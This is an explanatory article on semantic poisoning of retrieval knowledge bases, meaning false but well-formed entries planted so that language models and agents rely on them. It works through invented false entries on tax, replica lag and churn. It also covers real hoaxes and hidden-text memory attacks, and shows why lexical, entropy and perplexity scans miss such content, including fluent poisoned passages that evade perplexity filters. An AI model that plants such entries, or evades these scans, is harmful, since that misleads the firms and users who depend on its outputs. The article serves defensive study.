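# Semantic poisoning of retrieval knowledge bases: false content that passes automated scans

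## How language models use a knowledge base, and who can write to it

Semantic poisoning means deliberately placing well-formed but false content in a knowledge base so that a language model relies on it. A knowledge base is the set of stored documents from which a system fetches text for the model to use, such as a company's wiki, its operating procedures, or its notes on what the columns of a database mean. Each document or page is called an entry. A poisoned entry looks like the others because it is grammatical, on topic and properly laid out, but it contains something untrue.

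Companies keep a knowledge base because a model's training data ends at a certain date and doesn't include their private files. Further training is often impractical. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that it requires access to the model's weights, which many vendors withhold, and can damage the model's existing abilities. Most systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Updating the system then requires only editing a document, which makes the design attractive but also vulnerable.

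### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into passages, because a whole manual is too long to match against a single query. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of words, with some overlap between passages. This is fast, but it can split an idea across two passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out the process in seven stages, advises keeping headings, timestamps and authorship with the text during splitting.

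A smaller model, the encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training has taught it to give a question and a passage that answers it vectors that point in similar directions. When a question *q* arrives, the encoder turns that into a vector as well, and the system scores each passage *p* by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

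score(*q*, *p*) = E(*q*) · E(*p*)

The system keeps the passages with the highest scores. Many systems also run a keyword search alongside the vector search and merge the two rankings, since vector search works well for paraphrases and keyword search for product codes and proper names. A slower model, called a reranker, often then reorders the candidates. The system pastes the top few passages into the prompt next to the question, and the language model writes its answer, often with citations.

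All of these scores measure relevance. If someone asks whether a firm's order amounts include tax, a passage with the words "after tax" matches the question about as well as one with the words "before tax", and no step in the pipeline checks either passage against the orders. A citation doesn't help much either, because it will correctly point to the false entry. Some designs add a check, such as Corrective RAG, which Tang and colleagues describe. It grades the retrieved evidence and searches the web when the evidence looks poor, but the open web has nothing on how a private firm stores its orders.

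### From answering to acting

A question-answering system produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It can search, open files, run queries and change settings, and it chooses each step based on the last result.

In an agent, as Tang and colleagues put it, the model chooses at run time when to fetch text and how often, whereas the designer of a fixed pipeline settles this in advance. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested the agent approach at Microsoft in *AgenticRAG*. They gave models four tools, for searching a company's document store, finding a phrase within a document, opening a document and summarising what had accumulated. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard questions from the StackExchange forums, a single search had a recall of 8.4% at the first rank, which is roughly the share of cases in which the right document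 came out on top. The agent, which could search repeatedly, reached 49.6% but processed about 2.6 times as much text. With gains this large, companies will keep moving to agents. This could make poisoning less or more effective, because an agent that keeps reading may find an entry that contradicts the false one, or it may carry the false claim into its next search.

The larger difference is that an agent acts on what it reads. One example is Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product for keeping online services running. On Microsoft's community blog, one of the company's engineers describes giving it a runbook (a written procedure for operating a system or handling an incident). The agent carried out the diagnostic steps and emailed him the evidence. It can also restart, scale or harden a service, though Microsoft blocks it from deleting anything. In "Review" mode, a person approves each change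 to the infrastructure, while in "Autonomous" mode the agent makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but incident response plans default to Autonomous. Even in Review mode, the agent sends emails and chat posts without approval, because the approval buttons cover only infrastructure operations. The sample approval request in the documentation gives a symptom, a proposed restart and the expected downtime, but not the runbook, if any, behind the proposal.

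A two-person team at the software firm STCLab tested how much runbooks affect an agent by running the same model on the same alert with and without them. The team reported on the blog of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) that the investigation scored 4.6 out of 5 with the runbooks and 3.6 without. Most of the benefit came from lines that listed which data sources to skip. After the team added these lines, wasted tool calls fell from 16 to 2 per investigation. The scores deserve little weight because they cover one alert and the team graded its own system. Still, the agent stopped searching the sources that the runbook listed as ones to skip, and it would presumably have done the same if the runbook had been wrong.

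Wrong entries also do damage when a person acts on the model's advice. In March 2026 Fortune, drawing on the Financial Times, reported on a meeting at Amazon about a run of outages at its retail site. An internal document for the meeting had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference beforehand. Amazon disputes much of the coverage. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company classes this as user error. Nobody had planted the outdated page, but a planted page would take the same path through the model and the engineer to an outage.

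### What the files hold

A company knowledge base can be simple. In June 2026 Google published a specification for one, the Open Knowledge Format. *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) describes it as a directory of markdown files, which are ordinary text with a few marks for headings and links. Each file holds one concept and is identified by its path. The file begins with a short block of labelled fields, such as type, title and description, of which only the type is compulsory. The rest is free text with links to other files.

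Three kinds of entry matter most for what follows. Concept entries describe things the firm works with, such as a database table and the meaning of its columns. Runbooks give the procedures. Metric definitions state how the firm calculates the figures it reports, such as revenue or weekly active users. A model can't work out these facts for itself, and until recently many of them were known only to a few senior engineers.

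*Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal agent that covers 70,000 datasets on a platform with more than 3,500 internal users. The agent draws the official definitions of key metrics from Slack messages, Google Docs and pages in Notion, a note-taking tool, and retrieves the relevant ones by RAG. It can also query the tables directly when the stored description is missing or out of date.

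Knowledge bases that no one has tampered with can also contain contradictions. The sample files that Google supplies for a fictional retailer include two definitions of gross margin. The retailer changed its accounting in February 2026 and kept the old formula, which left out shipping costs, so that people could reproduce old reports. A reader who finds two conflicting definitions therefore has no reason to suspect tampering.

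### Who can write to it

Staff can write to a knowledge base, and so can contractors who hold the same accounts. Doing so may take little effort. Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* explains that in the preview version of Azure's agent, a user can type one chat command followed by a sentence, and the agent can then use that sentence as a fact in every later conversation with anyone on the team. Users with write permission can also upload documents. They can't edit a stored document, but they can replace it by uploading a new file with the same name, according to Microsoft's *Upload Knowledge Documents*.

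Agents also write to knowledge bases. Azure's agent will turn an investigation into a runbook on request and save it. About every half hour, it also writes its own notes on finished sessions, which it later uses whether or not anyone has reviewed them. OpenAI's agent prompts users to save what it has learned, in some cases to a memory that all users share. McVeety and Hormati (2026), in *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust*, expect the most valuable collections to be ones that some agents write continuously and other agents read. They describe an agent producing ten thousand entries overnight with no human author to hold to account, and the new version of the format adds optional fields for origin and approval in response. Agents that read such a collection can use other agents' mistakes as sources.

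People without an account can also add content to a knowledge base indirectly, if they control a web page it draws on. Microsoft lets users add a web page to the knowledge base by its URL, and suggests public product documentation and status pages. Google's sample agent drafts entries from a database, then crawls documentation on the web to fill them out.

An attacker who gets text into the base by any of these routes does not need to touch the model or the user's prompt. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks by the stage at which each attack first intervenes. In 42 of them, including the much-cited PoisonedRAG, the attacker plants content before retrieval. Only 4 of 56 papers on defence focus mainly on that stage, by protecting the knowledge base itself. These counts measure what researchers have studied, not how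 often attackers target real companies.

### Three entries, true and false

In this invented example, a firm sells goods online by subscription. Someone has altered a word or a number in each of these three entries from its knowledge base.

| Entry | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: order amounts | The orders table holds amounts before tax | The orders table holds amounts after tax |
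| Runbook: database failure | Switch to the replica only if its lag is below 5 seconds | Switch to the replica only if its lag is below 500 seconds |
| Metric definition: monthly churn | Customers lost in the month, divided by customers at the start of the month | Customers lost in the month, divided by customers at the end of the month |

**Order amounts.** "After tax" here means that the stored amount includes the tax. Suppose the tax rate is 20% and the table shows an order of $100. Under the true description, the amount excludes tax, so the customer paid $120, of which the firm owes $20 to the tax office. An agent that relies on the false description treats the $100 as the full price and calculates sales of $83.33 and tax of $16.67. Every revenue and tax figure calculated this way is a sixth too low, yet the query runs without an error message. People also mix up such columns when no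 attacker is involved. As an example of the difficulty, OpenAI shows a query of more than 180 lines that computes both gross revenue and revenue with tax.

A replica is a second copy of a database, ready to take over if the main one fails. In the common asynchronous setup, the main database accepts each change before sending it to the replica, so the replica runs slightly behind, by a delay called the lag. If the main database fails for good, any change that hasn't reached the replica is lost. *Log-Shipping Standby Servers*, a part of the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL that Crunchy Data hosts, warns of this. Another passage of the manual, which a user quoted in the mailing-list thread *How to Qualifying or quantify risk of loss in asynchronous replication*, adds that the loss is proportional to the delay at the moment of the switch. If the firm takes 40 orders a second, the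 true rule puts at most 200 of them at risk, while the false rule allows a lag of more than eight minutes and puts up to 20,000 at risk. On a quiet day nobody would notice the error, because the lag is small and both rules lead to the same action. They lead to different actions only in an emergency, when an agent may be acting alone.

Far shorter gaps have caused a lot of trouble. In October 2018, maintenance work, not a false runbook, cut the connection between two sites run by GitHub, which hosts software projects, for 43 seconds. During that time, its East Coast data centre accepted changes that did not reach the West Coast (InfoQ, 2018). GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) records 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service. GitHub lost no user data in the end, but more than a week later its engineers were still reconciling a few seconds' worth of changes by hand.

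Churn is the rate at which a firm loses customers. For example, a firm that starts the month with 1,000 customers, loses 100 and gains 300 ends with 1,200.

- True definition: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10.0%
- False definition: 100 ÷ 1,200 = 8.3%

The false figure equals the true one multiplied by the starting count and divided by the final count. The two agree when a firm's size is constant, but the false figure makes a growing firm look better than it is and a shrinking firm look worse (with 100 lost and none gained, it is 11.1% instead of 10%). Because the error changes from month to month, there is no fixed discrepancy for an accountant to notice.

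Because churn compounds, a gap of 1.7 percentage points a month makes a large difference over time. At 10.0% monthly churn, about 28% of today's customers remain after a year, and the average customer stays 10 months. At 8.3%, about 35% remain, and the average stay is 12 months. If the firm uses the false 8.3% figure to decide how much to spend on winning a customer, it will set that budget 20% too high. The faster the firm grows, the more the false figure understates churn.

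## What semantic poisoning is, and what it is not

The altered entries about order amounts, replica lag and churn have four things in common, which together make a working definition. An entry is semantically poisoned if:

1. its content is false or misleading;
2. it is as well formed as the entries around it;
3. it works because the model believes it, not because it gives the model orders;
4. someone placed it there on purpose.

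"Believes" is shorthand. It means only that the model's answer or plan depends on the claim and would have come out differently without it.

The definition requires false content because it would otherwise cover a supplier who posts an accurate price list where a customer's purchasing agent is likely to find it. The supplier wants to influence a model, but the model ends up better informed. The definition requires well-formed text because it would otherwise include pages padded with random-looking strings that raise their search ranking. Such pages can do just as much damage, but they contain strings that a scan can detect, and well-formed entries do not. The condition about orders separates poisoning from prompt injection, and the condition about purpose separates it from ordinary mistakes.

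A metric definition is a convention, so dividing lost customers by the month's closing count is not wrong in itself. The altered churn entry is false because it implies that this firm has adopted that formula, when in fact a contractor quietly edited the page. The same words would be true if the finance director had openly changed the formula, even if the new figure were flattering. Judging such an entry therefore requires finding out what the firm decided, which can't be determined from the text and the sales data alone.

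### The hot dog champion

A public example dates from February 2026, when Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a made-up post on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon cited the post as fact. This took less than 24 hours, according to Futurism, and Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim as fact. The other chatbots occasionally noted that the post might be a joke, but seemed to stop after Germain added the words "this is not satire".

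The post meets all four conditions, if a search engine's index counts as a knowledge base. The line about satire is the most instructive part because it contains no command to the model. It is another false statement, and it apparently led the model to accept the others.

The speed also shows that the chatbots must have found the page by searching, since companies do not retrain large models overnight. The title of security writer Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) therefore names the wrong mechanism. The answers later changed. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* quotes a newer Google reply that no prominent technology journalist is known for competitive hot dog eating. A reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from another chatbot, Grok, that described Germain's post as deliberately fake. By then a search could turn up news coverage of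 the hoax, though the companies may also have intervened manually. A false entry in a company wiki will get no such coverage, and it is likely to be the only entry on its subject, as Germain's post presumably was at first.

### Injection, training data and invention

Infosecurity Magazine, in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The false note about tax fits that definition, since no developer intended the agent to understate revenue. A defender will find it more useful to define prompt injection narrowly, as text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. A model that never obeyed anything written in a document it had fetched would be immune to prompt injection in this narrower sense, but it would still read that the orders table holds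 amounts after tax and report revenue a sixth too low. Some researchers call this an attack by content.

Poisoned training data changes the model itself. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, published by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks), gives the example of a competitor who creates falsified documents for training, so that the model's outputs reflect them. The falsehood is then somewhere in the model's weights, and the developer has to retrain or otherwise alter the model to remove it. A poisoned knowledge base entry is in a single file, so whoever finds it can delete it. Later answers will then be free of the false claim, unless an agent has already copied it into its own notes. The same web page can do both kinds of harm if a search tool fetches it and a crawler also collects it for training.

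A model can also give a false answer when the retrieved passages contain nothing false. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* attributes much of this to hallucination, in which the model fills gaps in its knowledge with statistically likely text. One of its examples is Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot misinformed travellers. An investigator can distinguish hallucination from poisoning by checking whether the retrieved passages contain the false claim.

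The first remedy OWASP lists for misinformation is RAG, drawing on "relevant and verified information from trusted external databases". That advice holds only as long as the information really is verified and the database is trustworthy. A firm that adopts RAG to reduce fabricated answers also takes on a risk of poisoning, though RAG is probably still worthwhile for most firms.

When an agent saves a made-up claim in its notes, the next agent to read them repeats an error that nobody planted in the knowledge base, rather than making one up itself.

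### Whether intent matters

Honest errors differ from poisoned entries only in how they came to be written. An engineer who means to type 5 seconds and types 500 produces the same runbook as a saboteur who types 500 to cause an outage. The two files match byte for byte, so no examination of the text could tell them apart. The retriever ranks them equally, and an agent that relies on either puts the same 20,000 orders at risk.

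Intent does matter for how the firm responds. The firm will give a careless engineer a reminder, but dismiss or sue a malicious one. After finding a planted entry, it should also close the responsible person's account and review all their other edits, which would be excessive after a typo.

Intent also affects where errors occur. Suppose a knowledge base holds 10,000 entries, of which 50 govern database failures or published figures. If honest mistakes are spread at random, about one in 200 will be in those 50. An attacker can target those entries from the start, choose a plausible number, and edit the neighbouring page that would have exposed it. So a firm that knows how often its checks catch honest mistakes doesn't know much about how often they would catch planted errors.

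The condition about purpose seems unnecessary for designing checks, because a check that catches a planted 500 will also catch a mistyped one. The condition is still useful for estimating what will get past the checks, because attackers, unlike people who make typing errors, adapt to them.

People can also spread a deliberate falsehood without meaning to deceive anyone. In early 2024 the researcher Osmanovic Thunström and her team began to publicise bixonimania, a disease they had invented. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that they used two blog posts and two preprints, whose lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser". Several popular chatbots then presented the condition as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Some people were fooled too.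 Futurism quotes a journal's retraction notice for a paper that contained "one reference to a fictitious disease". The team had planted the preprints deliberately, but whoever cited them had presumably made an honest mistake, which a system that fetched the citing paper would repeat.

### Hard cases

A true statement can mislead through what it leaves out. For example, someone might write the entry "The orders table holds every order since 2019", knowing that cancelled orders stay in the table. If customers cancel 8% of orders and these are of average size, an agent that adds up the table will report sales 8.7% too high (100 ÷ 92). A fact-checker who checks each sentence would pass the entry. The words "or misleading" in the definition cover such cases, but they need a limit, because every entry leaves something out. A workable limit is to count an entry as misleading only if a competent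 reader who relied on it would get the wrong answer to the question it is meant to answer.

Other claims were true last year. The retailer in Google's sample files kept its old gross margin formula for good reason, and that isn't poisoning. But if someone uploads last year's page over this year's, the entry is poisoned, even though every sentence in it was once true and approved, because it now passes for the current rule. A page that becomes outdated on its own, like the wiki page in Amazon's account of its outage, isn't poisoned, because there is no culprit. The definition also excludes an employee who notices a stale page and leaves it alone out of spite, because the employee didn't place the content there. This exclusion is a little arbitrary, since the agent that reads the page is no better off.

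Disputed claims are harder to classify. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. An instruction hidden in the button plants in the assistant's memory the claim that Relecloud, a fictitious firm, is the best cloud provider for enterprises. Weeks later the assistant recommends Relecloud, and the finance chief's company commits millions to it. Microsoft reports numerous real attempts of this sort.

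Nobody can look up whether a provider is "the best". Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant quoted by Futurism, describes how any firm can post a list of the year's best waterproof shoes with its own brand on top. It would be odd to call that list false when a rival's list is just as self-serving. However, an entry can misrepresent the status of an opinion. "Relecloud is the best provider" is, within limits, a matter of taste, but "our purchasing team has chosen Relecloud" is a factual claim that one phone call can refute. The definition doesn't cover a contested opinion that the entry labels as one, even if the opinion is bad.

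A false fact can also arrive in hidden text. In August 2026 the security firm Forcepoint published *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an analysis by its researcher Syed Hassan Faizan. It discusses assistants that keep a memory between conversations. In his scenario, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. The page contains a block of text that a browser doesn't show, but the program that extracts text for the model picks it up. The block names a made-up company as the official provider of emergency bookings. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company. Faizan labels the example a concept, not a full attack.

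The hidden text described in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* combines a false claim with orders to remember it and always recommend the company. The attack depends largely on those orders. In Faizan's demonstration code, the assistant stores a passage only if it matches one of three patterns, two of which are phrases about what to do in future. In his sample record, the assistant retrieves the claim a month later with no order attached. The case is best described as a prompt injection that leaves a semantically poisoned memory behind. Hiding the text also gives defenders a clue that an ordinary false entry lacks, because they can compare what the page displays with what the program extracts.

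Faizan's proposed defence is a risk score. A memory gains 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar outside contact, 40 for contradicting an existing memory and 20 for involving a sensitive subject such as payments. He ranks company wikis and internal knowledge bases as low-risk sources. The scheme is sensible for facts picked up from strange web pages. The demonstration code uses simpler rules, under which the runbook's false lag limit of 500 seconds and the true limit of 5 seconds would both score 25 out of 100, solely because no user had confirmed them. The code blocks only memories that score 50 or more, so the assistant would pass on either limit with the words "Based on verified memory".

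That runbook is the hardest case for the definition, because a runbook consists of instructions, such as "Switch to the replica only if its lag is below 500 seconds." Firms give runbooks to agents so that the agents will follow them, and an agent forbidden to obey retrieved text could not use the true runbook either. The false step differs from a prompt injection in where the goal comes from. The firm asked the agent to restore the database, and the entry offers a way to do that, implying that the step is safe and that the firm's engineers approved it. A line telling the agent to email the customer list to a stranger would instead introduce the attacker's own goal.

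The two examples are easy to separate, but many possible cases fall between them. An attacker could present the email as a routine backup step, and it would then also work by being believed. Faizan includes "fake internal procedures" among the things attackers want an agent to remember. In such cases, it may help to ask what would have caught the attack. A filter for suspicious commands might catch the email, but only someone who knows the right number of seconds, or can work it out, will catch the 500.

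### Where OWASP and MITRE put these cases

Two public catalogues name these problems, but neither has a separate category for semantic poisoning. One is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and OWASP (2026) published its current edition on 3 August. The other is *ATLAS* (2026), in which MITRE, an American non-profit, lists ways to attack AI systems.

A poisoned entry could fit under several of OWASP's headings, but Vector and Embedding Weaknesses is the closest. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* summarises it as RAG systems that leak data between customers "or ingest poisoned documents". SC Media notes that in the 2025 edition the heading also covered sources that contradict each other and so make a model's answers inaccurate or outdated, which can happen without an attacker. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the scope has not changed since.

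Data and Model Poisoning is mainly about training, but OWASP's 2025 summary of it also mentions tampering with "embedding data", which could include the vectors of a knowledge base. Misinformation, in CyberSaint's summary, means wrong output that people or systems act on as fact, whatever produced it. A false churn definition could therefore count as a vector weakness when someone uploads it and as misinformation when the finance director quotes the result. LLM09 was Misinformation in 2025 and is Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2026, so references to category numbers need to include the year.

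OWASP first published a second list, for agents, in December 2025. Invicti says the first list treats the model as a component, and the second treats it as an actor with tools and memory. An agent that follows a false runbook is plainly an actor, but the false page is stored in a component. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two. OWASP advises people to read both lists.

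MITRE classifies attacks by what the attacker does. Its technique *RAG Poisoning* covers malicious content in data that a RAG system indexes, and it groups "false or misleading information" with prompt injections. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* also groups the two, for documents that an agent reaches through its tools. *Retrieval Content Crafting*, which covers writing such content, does note that the content can be used without an injection.

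MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* has the name closest to semantic poisoning, but it is a narrower technique. An attacker hides a fake document inside a real one, so that the model treats part of a single search result as a separate result. This depends on imitating the format in which the system presents documents, and the fake document could contain anything.

On the wording of these definitions, the cases sort roughly as follows:

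| Case | OWASP, 2026 edition | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| False concept entry or metric definition | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses; Misinformation once someone acts on it | RAG Poisoning |
| False runbook step that an agent carries out | The same two, and Excessive Agency if the agent had more power than it needed | RAG Poisoning |
| Order to the model, planted in an entry | Prompt Injection | RAG Poisoning and indirect Prompt Injection |
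| Forcepoint's hidden text | Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection and Prompt Obfuscation |
| Falsified training documents | Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning |
| The model's own invention | Misinformation | None, unless an attacker exploits it |
| Honest error or outdated page | Misinformation; arguably Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None |

Some cells in the last column are empty because MITRE catalogues attacks and leaves out accidents. This makes it hard for a team investigating a wrong figure to choose a MITRE label, because the right one depends on whether someone introduced the error deliberately, which is often the last thing the team learns. OWASP's Misinformation heading avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the cause.

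That choice makes poisoning hard to count. Invicti reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 real incidents for the 2026 edition of its list, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners had voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap of any entry. Some of those incidents may have begun with a bad page in a knowledge base, and a few of those pages may have been planted, but the category is defined by wrong output, so the data can't show how many. MITRE rates RAG Poisoning as "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", its rating for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

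## Why word patterns, entropy and perplexity do not reveal a false statement

A firm can run every page through automated scans before adding it to the knowledge base. Three common kinds take little compute. A lexical scan looks for listed words, phrases or character patterns, an entropy scan looks for strings whose characters are too evenly mixed to be words, and a perplexity scan looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Each scan still finds the problem it was built to find, but its result doesn't depend on whether the page is true. This is easy to check on the three altered entries about order amounts, replica lag and churn.

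### Pattern matching

*ctxsentry*, a free tool that scans files before an AI coding agent reads them, is a typical lexical scanner. Some of its rules match phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Others match sentences that address "the assistant" and name an action, such as installing a program or sending a file. Still others detect things a human reader would miss, including zero-width characters, white text on a white page, and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The scanner also undoes disguises such as lookalike letters, decodes base64 (a way of writing any data with 64 printable characters), and scans the results.

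None of these rules matches either version of the example entries. The false note on order amounts contains no instructions to the model and no hidden content. A defender could add "after tax" to the list of suspicious phrases, but the rule would then also match accurate pages about prices.

*ctxsentry* makes no mistakes on its own benchmark of 20 malicious and 25 harmless files. That score means little, because the developer maintains both the rules and the files, and the software won't build if any result gets worse. A more informative run on a real repository of 3,300 files produced 733 findings at first and 5 after the developer adjusted the rules. Any usable lexical scan needs this kind of tuning, which stops it from flagging ordinary prose, including semantically poisoned entries.

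The developers mostly acknowledge these tools' limits. The *ctxsentry* documentation warns that a new paraphrase without known markers can slip through. *Read-only scanner for prompt-injection and LLM anti-analysis text in files*, a similar tool, checks only "known phrase families". PromptShield's *Secure LLM Inputs* describes a scanner for hidden characters that does not "parse the meaning of the English text", so a plainly typed order to ignore previous commands will pass.

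LatticeFlow's *RAG Knowledge Base Poisoning* check is narrower than its name suggests. It scores each document 1 if it is clean and 0 if it contains instructions aimed at the model, then averages the scores. It goes beyond a fixed list of phrases, and it deliberately passes how-to guides because every procedure is full of imperatives. This design is sensible for catching prompt injection, but the runbook with the 500-second limit also scores 1. A knowledge base in which every metric definition was wrong could average 1.0, which LatticeFlow explains as "the knowledge base is clean". A manager who sees only the score could easily assume it covers false content too.

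### Shannon entropy

Keys and passwords are harder to list than attack phrases because each one is different. What most keys have in common is that they look random, and Shannon entropy is a way to measure this:

H(*s*) = −Σ p(*c*) log₂ p(*c*)

Here *s* is the string, the sum runs over each distinct character *c* in *s*, and p(*c*) is the number of times *c* occurs divided by the length of *s*. The result is in bits per character. A string of one repeated character scores 0, and a string of *n* different characters scores log₂ *n*, the maximum for its length. The sample code for *secretscan 0.2.1*, a scanner for leaked keys, computes this quantity.

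In the word "start", t makes up two fifths of the characters and s, a and r one fifth each, so the entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.92 bits. The three letters of "end" are all different, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

*detect-secrets*, a scanner from the review site Yelp, combines patterns for keys with a known format, an entropy test for strings without one, and a keyword test for variable names that programmers tend to give to passwords. By default, the entropy test flags base64 strings above 4.5 bits and hexadecimal strings above 3.0 (hexadecimal has only 16 symbols, so its entropy can't exceed 4). Classifyre, a tool that builds on *detect-secrets*, keeps these defaults, with a warning that lower limits catch more secrets but raise more false alarms. GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* also requires the value to have at least 16 characters and to be assigned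 to a variable whose name contains a word such as "token" or "credential".

A string needs at least 23 different characters to exceed 4.5 bits of entropy per character, because log₂ 22 is 4.46. A random base64 key of 40 characters averages about 4.8, so the test usually catches it. Ordinary English words score far lower. The table gives the entropy of the changed part of each example entry, then of the whole sentence, including spaces.

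| Entry | Changed part, true → false | Bits | Whole sentence, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order amounts | "before" → "after" | 2.25 → 2.32 | 3.84 → 3.83 |
| Replica lag | "5" → "500" | 0 → 0.92 | 3.98 → 4.06 |
| Churn | "start" → "end" | 1.92 → 1.58 | 3.89 → 3.89 |

All of these values are below 4.5, and the false versions are not consistently higher or lower than the true ones. In the first entry, the false word has higher entropy than the true one, but the false sentence has lower entropy than the true sentence. In the third, the false word has lower entropy. A limit of 2.3 bits would catch "after", but it would also flag "table", "month" and every other five-letter word without a repeated letter, and it would miss "end".

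Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of characters. "Net of tax, gross of fees" and "Net of fees, gross of tax" contain the same characters, so they have the same entropy, although they describe different accounts.

The test also misses some secrets. One of the sample strings for *secretscan 0.2.1* is the base64 encoding of "supersecretpassword". Its entropy is 3.99 bits, below the default limit of *detect-secrets*. The *detect-secrets* documentation describes only a set of heuristics for preventing "obvious cases".

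### Perplexity

Perplexity comes closer to reading, because a language model computes it. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, gives the usual formula, which in slightly different notation is:

PPL(*d*) = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

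Here *d* is the document, *N* is its number of tokens, *w*ᵢ is the *i*th token, and P is the probability the model gives that token given the earlier ones. The sum runs over all positions, log is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 28, the perplexity would be 28. Lower values mean more predictable text. Qian used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that ordinary passages from a question-answering dataset had an average perplexity of 28.4, with 95% of them below 48.6.

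Defenders adopted perplexity to catch machine-optimised attacks, in which a program swaps tokens, often producing gibberish, until a model misbehaves or a search engine ranks the page first. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes a scanner that computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt and flags anything above 1845.65, which is far beyond normal prose. It catches 49 of 50 such attacks, but this follows from NVIDIA setting the limit at the second-lowest value among the same 50. Its false alarm rate, only 0.04% of harmless prompts, is more informative. The limit is for English only, and NVIDIA expects many more false alarms on other languages and on code.

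The measure also works well against early attacks on knowledge bases. With a limit of 50, Qian flagged 94.2% of the passages from a 2023 attack and 78.6% of those from PoisonedRAG, as reimplemented for the comparison. But the same limit flagged only 8.7% of passages that Qian had optimised to stay fluent. The limit was set to flag just under 5% of clean passages, so it detects the fluent passages only slightly better than random flagging would.

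Perplexity averages over the whole document, which makes a single false word hard to detect. If the model assigns one token a probability *k* times lower than that of the token it replaced, the perplexity of a document with *N* tokens rises by a factor of *k* to the power 1/*N*, ignoring any effect on later tokens. Suppose a runbook has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 28.4. Replacing "5" with "500" raises the perplexity to only 29.1 if "500" is ten times less likely. To push the runbook over the limit of 50, "500" would have to be about 4 × 10²⁴ times less likely than "5".

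The false version can also have lower perplexity than the true one. Suppose a firm's reporting week starts on Thursday, and someone changes the entry to "Monday". Most reporting weeks start on Monday, so a model might give that word a probability of 40% and "Thursday" 2%. In an entry of 20 tokens, the change lowers the perplexity by about 14%. A filter that favored predictable text would therefore favor the false version. This is probably common in company knowledge bases, because staff mostly record facts that a newcomer or a model wouldn't guess.

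*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) reports a similar result for planted documents that make a model's answers vague instead of false. On one dataset, perplexity separated planted from clean documents with an AUC of 0.548, meaning that in a random pair of one planted and one clean document, the planted one had the higher perplexity 54.8% of the time. Chance would give 50%. On financial text, the planted documents were more fluent than the clean ones. Reversing the threshold to reject very fluent text would also discard good passages.

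*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that the perplexity of a whole text was ineffective for detecting poisoned entries, so it splits each text in two and compares the parts. This should work when an attacker has attached a garbled string to a fluent passage, but it should not catch the false runbook, because both halves of it are fluent.

NVIDIA also offers a rule that treats low perplexity as suspicious. It flags prompts whose length divided by perplexity exceeds 89.79, presumably because handwritten jailbreaks tend to be long and readable. The rule catches 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless prompts. If length means characters, a 3,000-character runbook with a perplexity of 28 would score 107 and be flagged, whether it gave a time limit of 5 seconds or 500.

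### Why a better threshold does not help

One might hope that these scans only need better settings, or a cleverer measure. Imagine a second online shop that stores its order amounts with tax included. Its knowledge base contains the sentence "The orders table holds amounts after tax", and there the sentence is true. In the first firm's knowledge base, the same sentence is false. The general argument goes as follows:

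1. A scan's verdict on an entry depends only on the text of the entry.
2. The same text can be true in one knowledge base and false in another.
3. The scan therefore gives the same verdict in both.
4. So a rule that catches a larger share of such falsehoods must also flag an equally large share of the matching truths.

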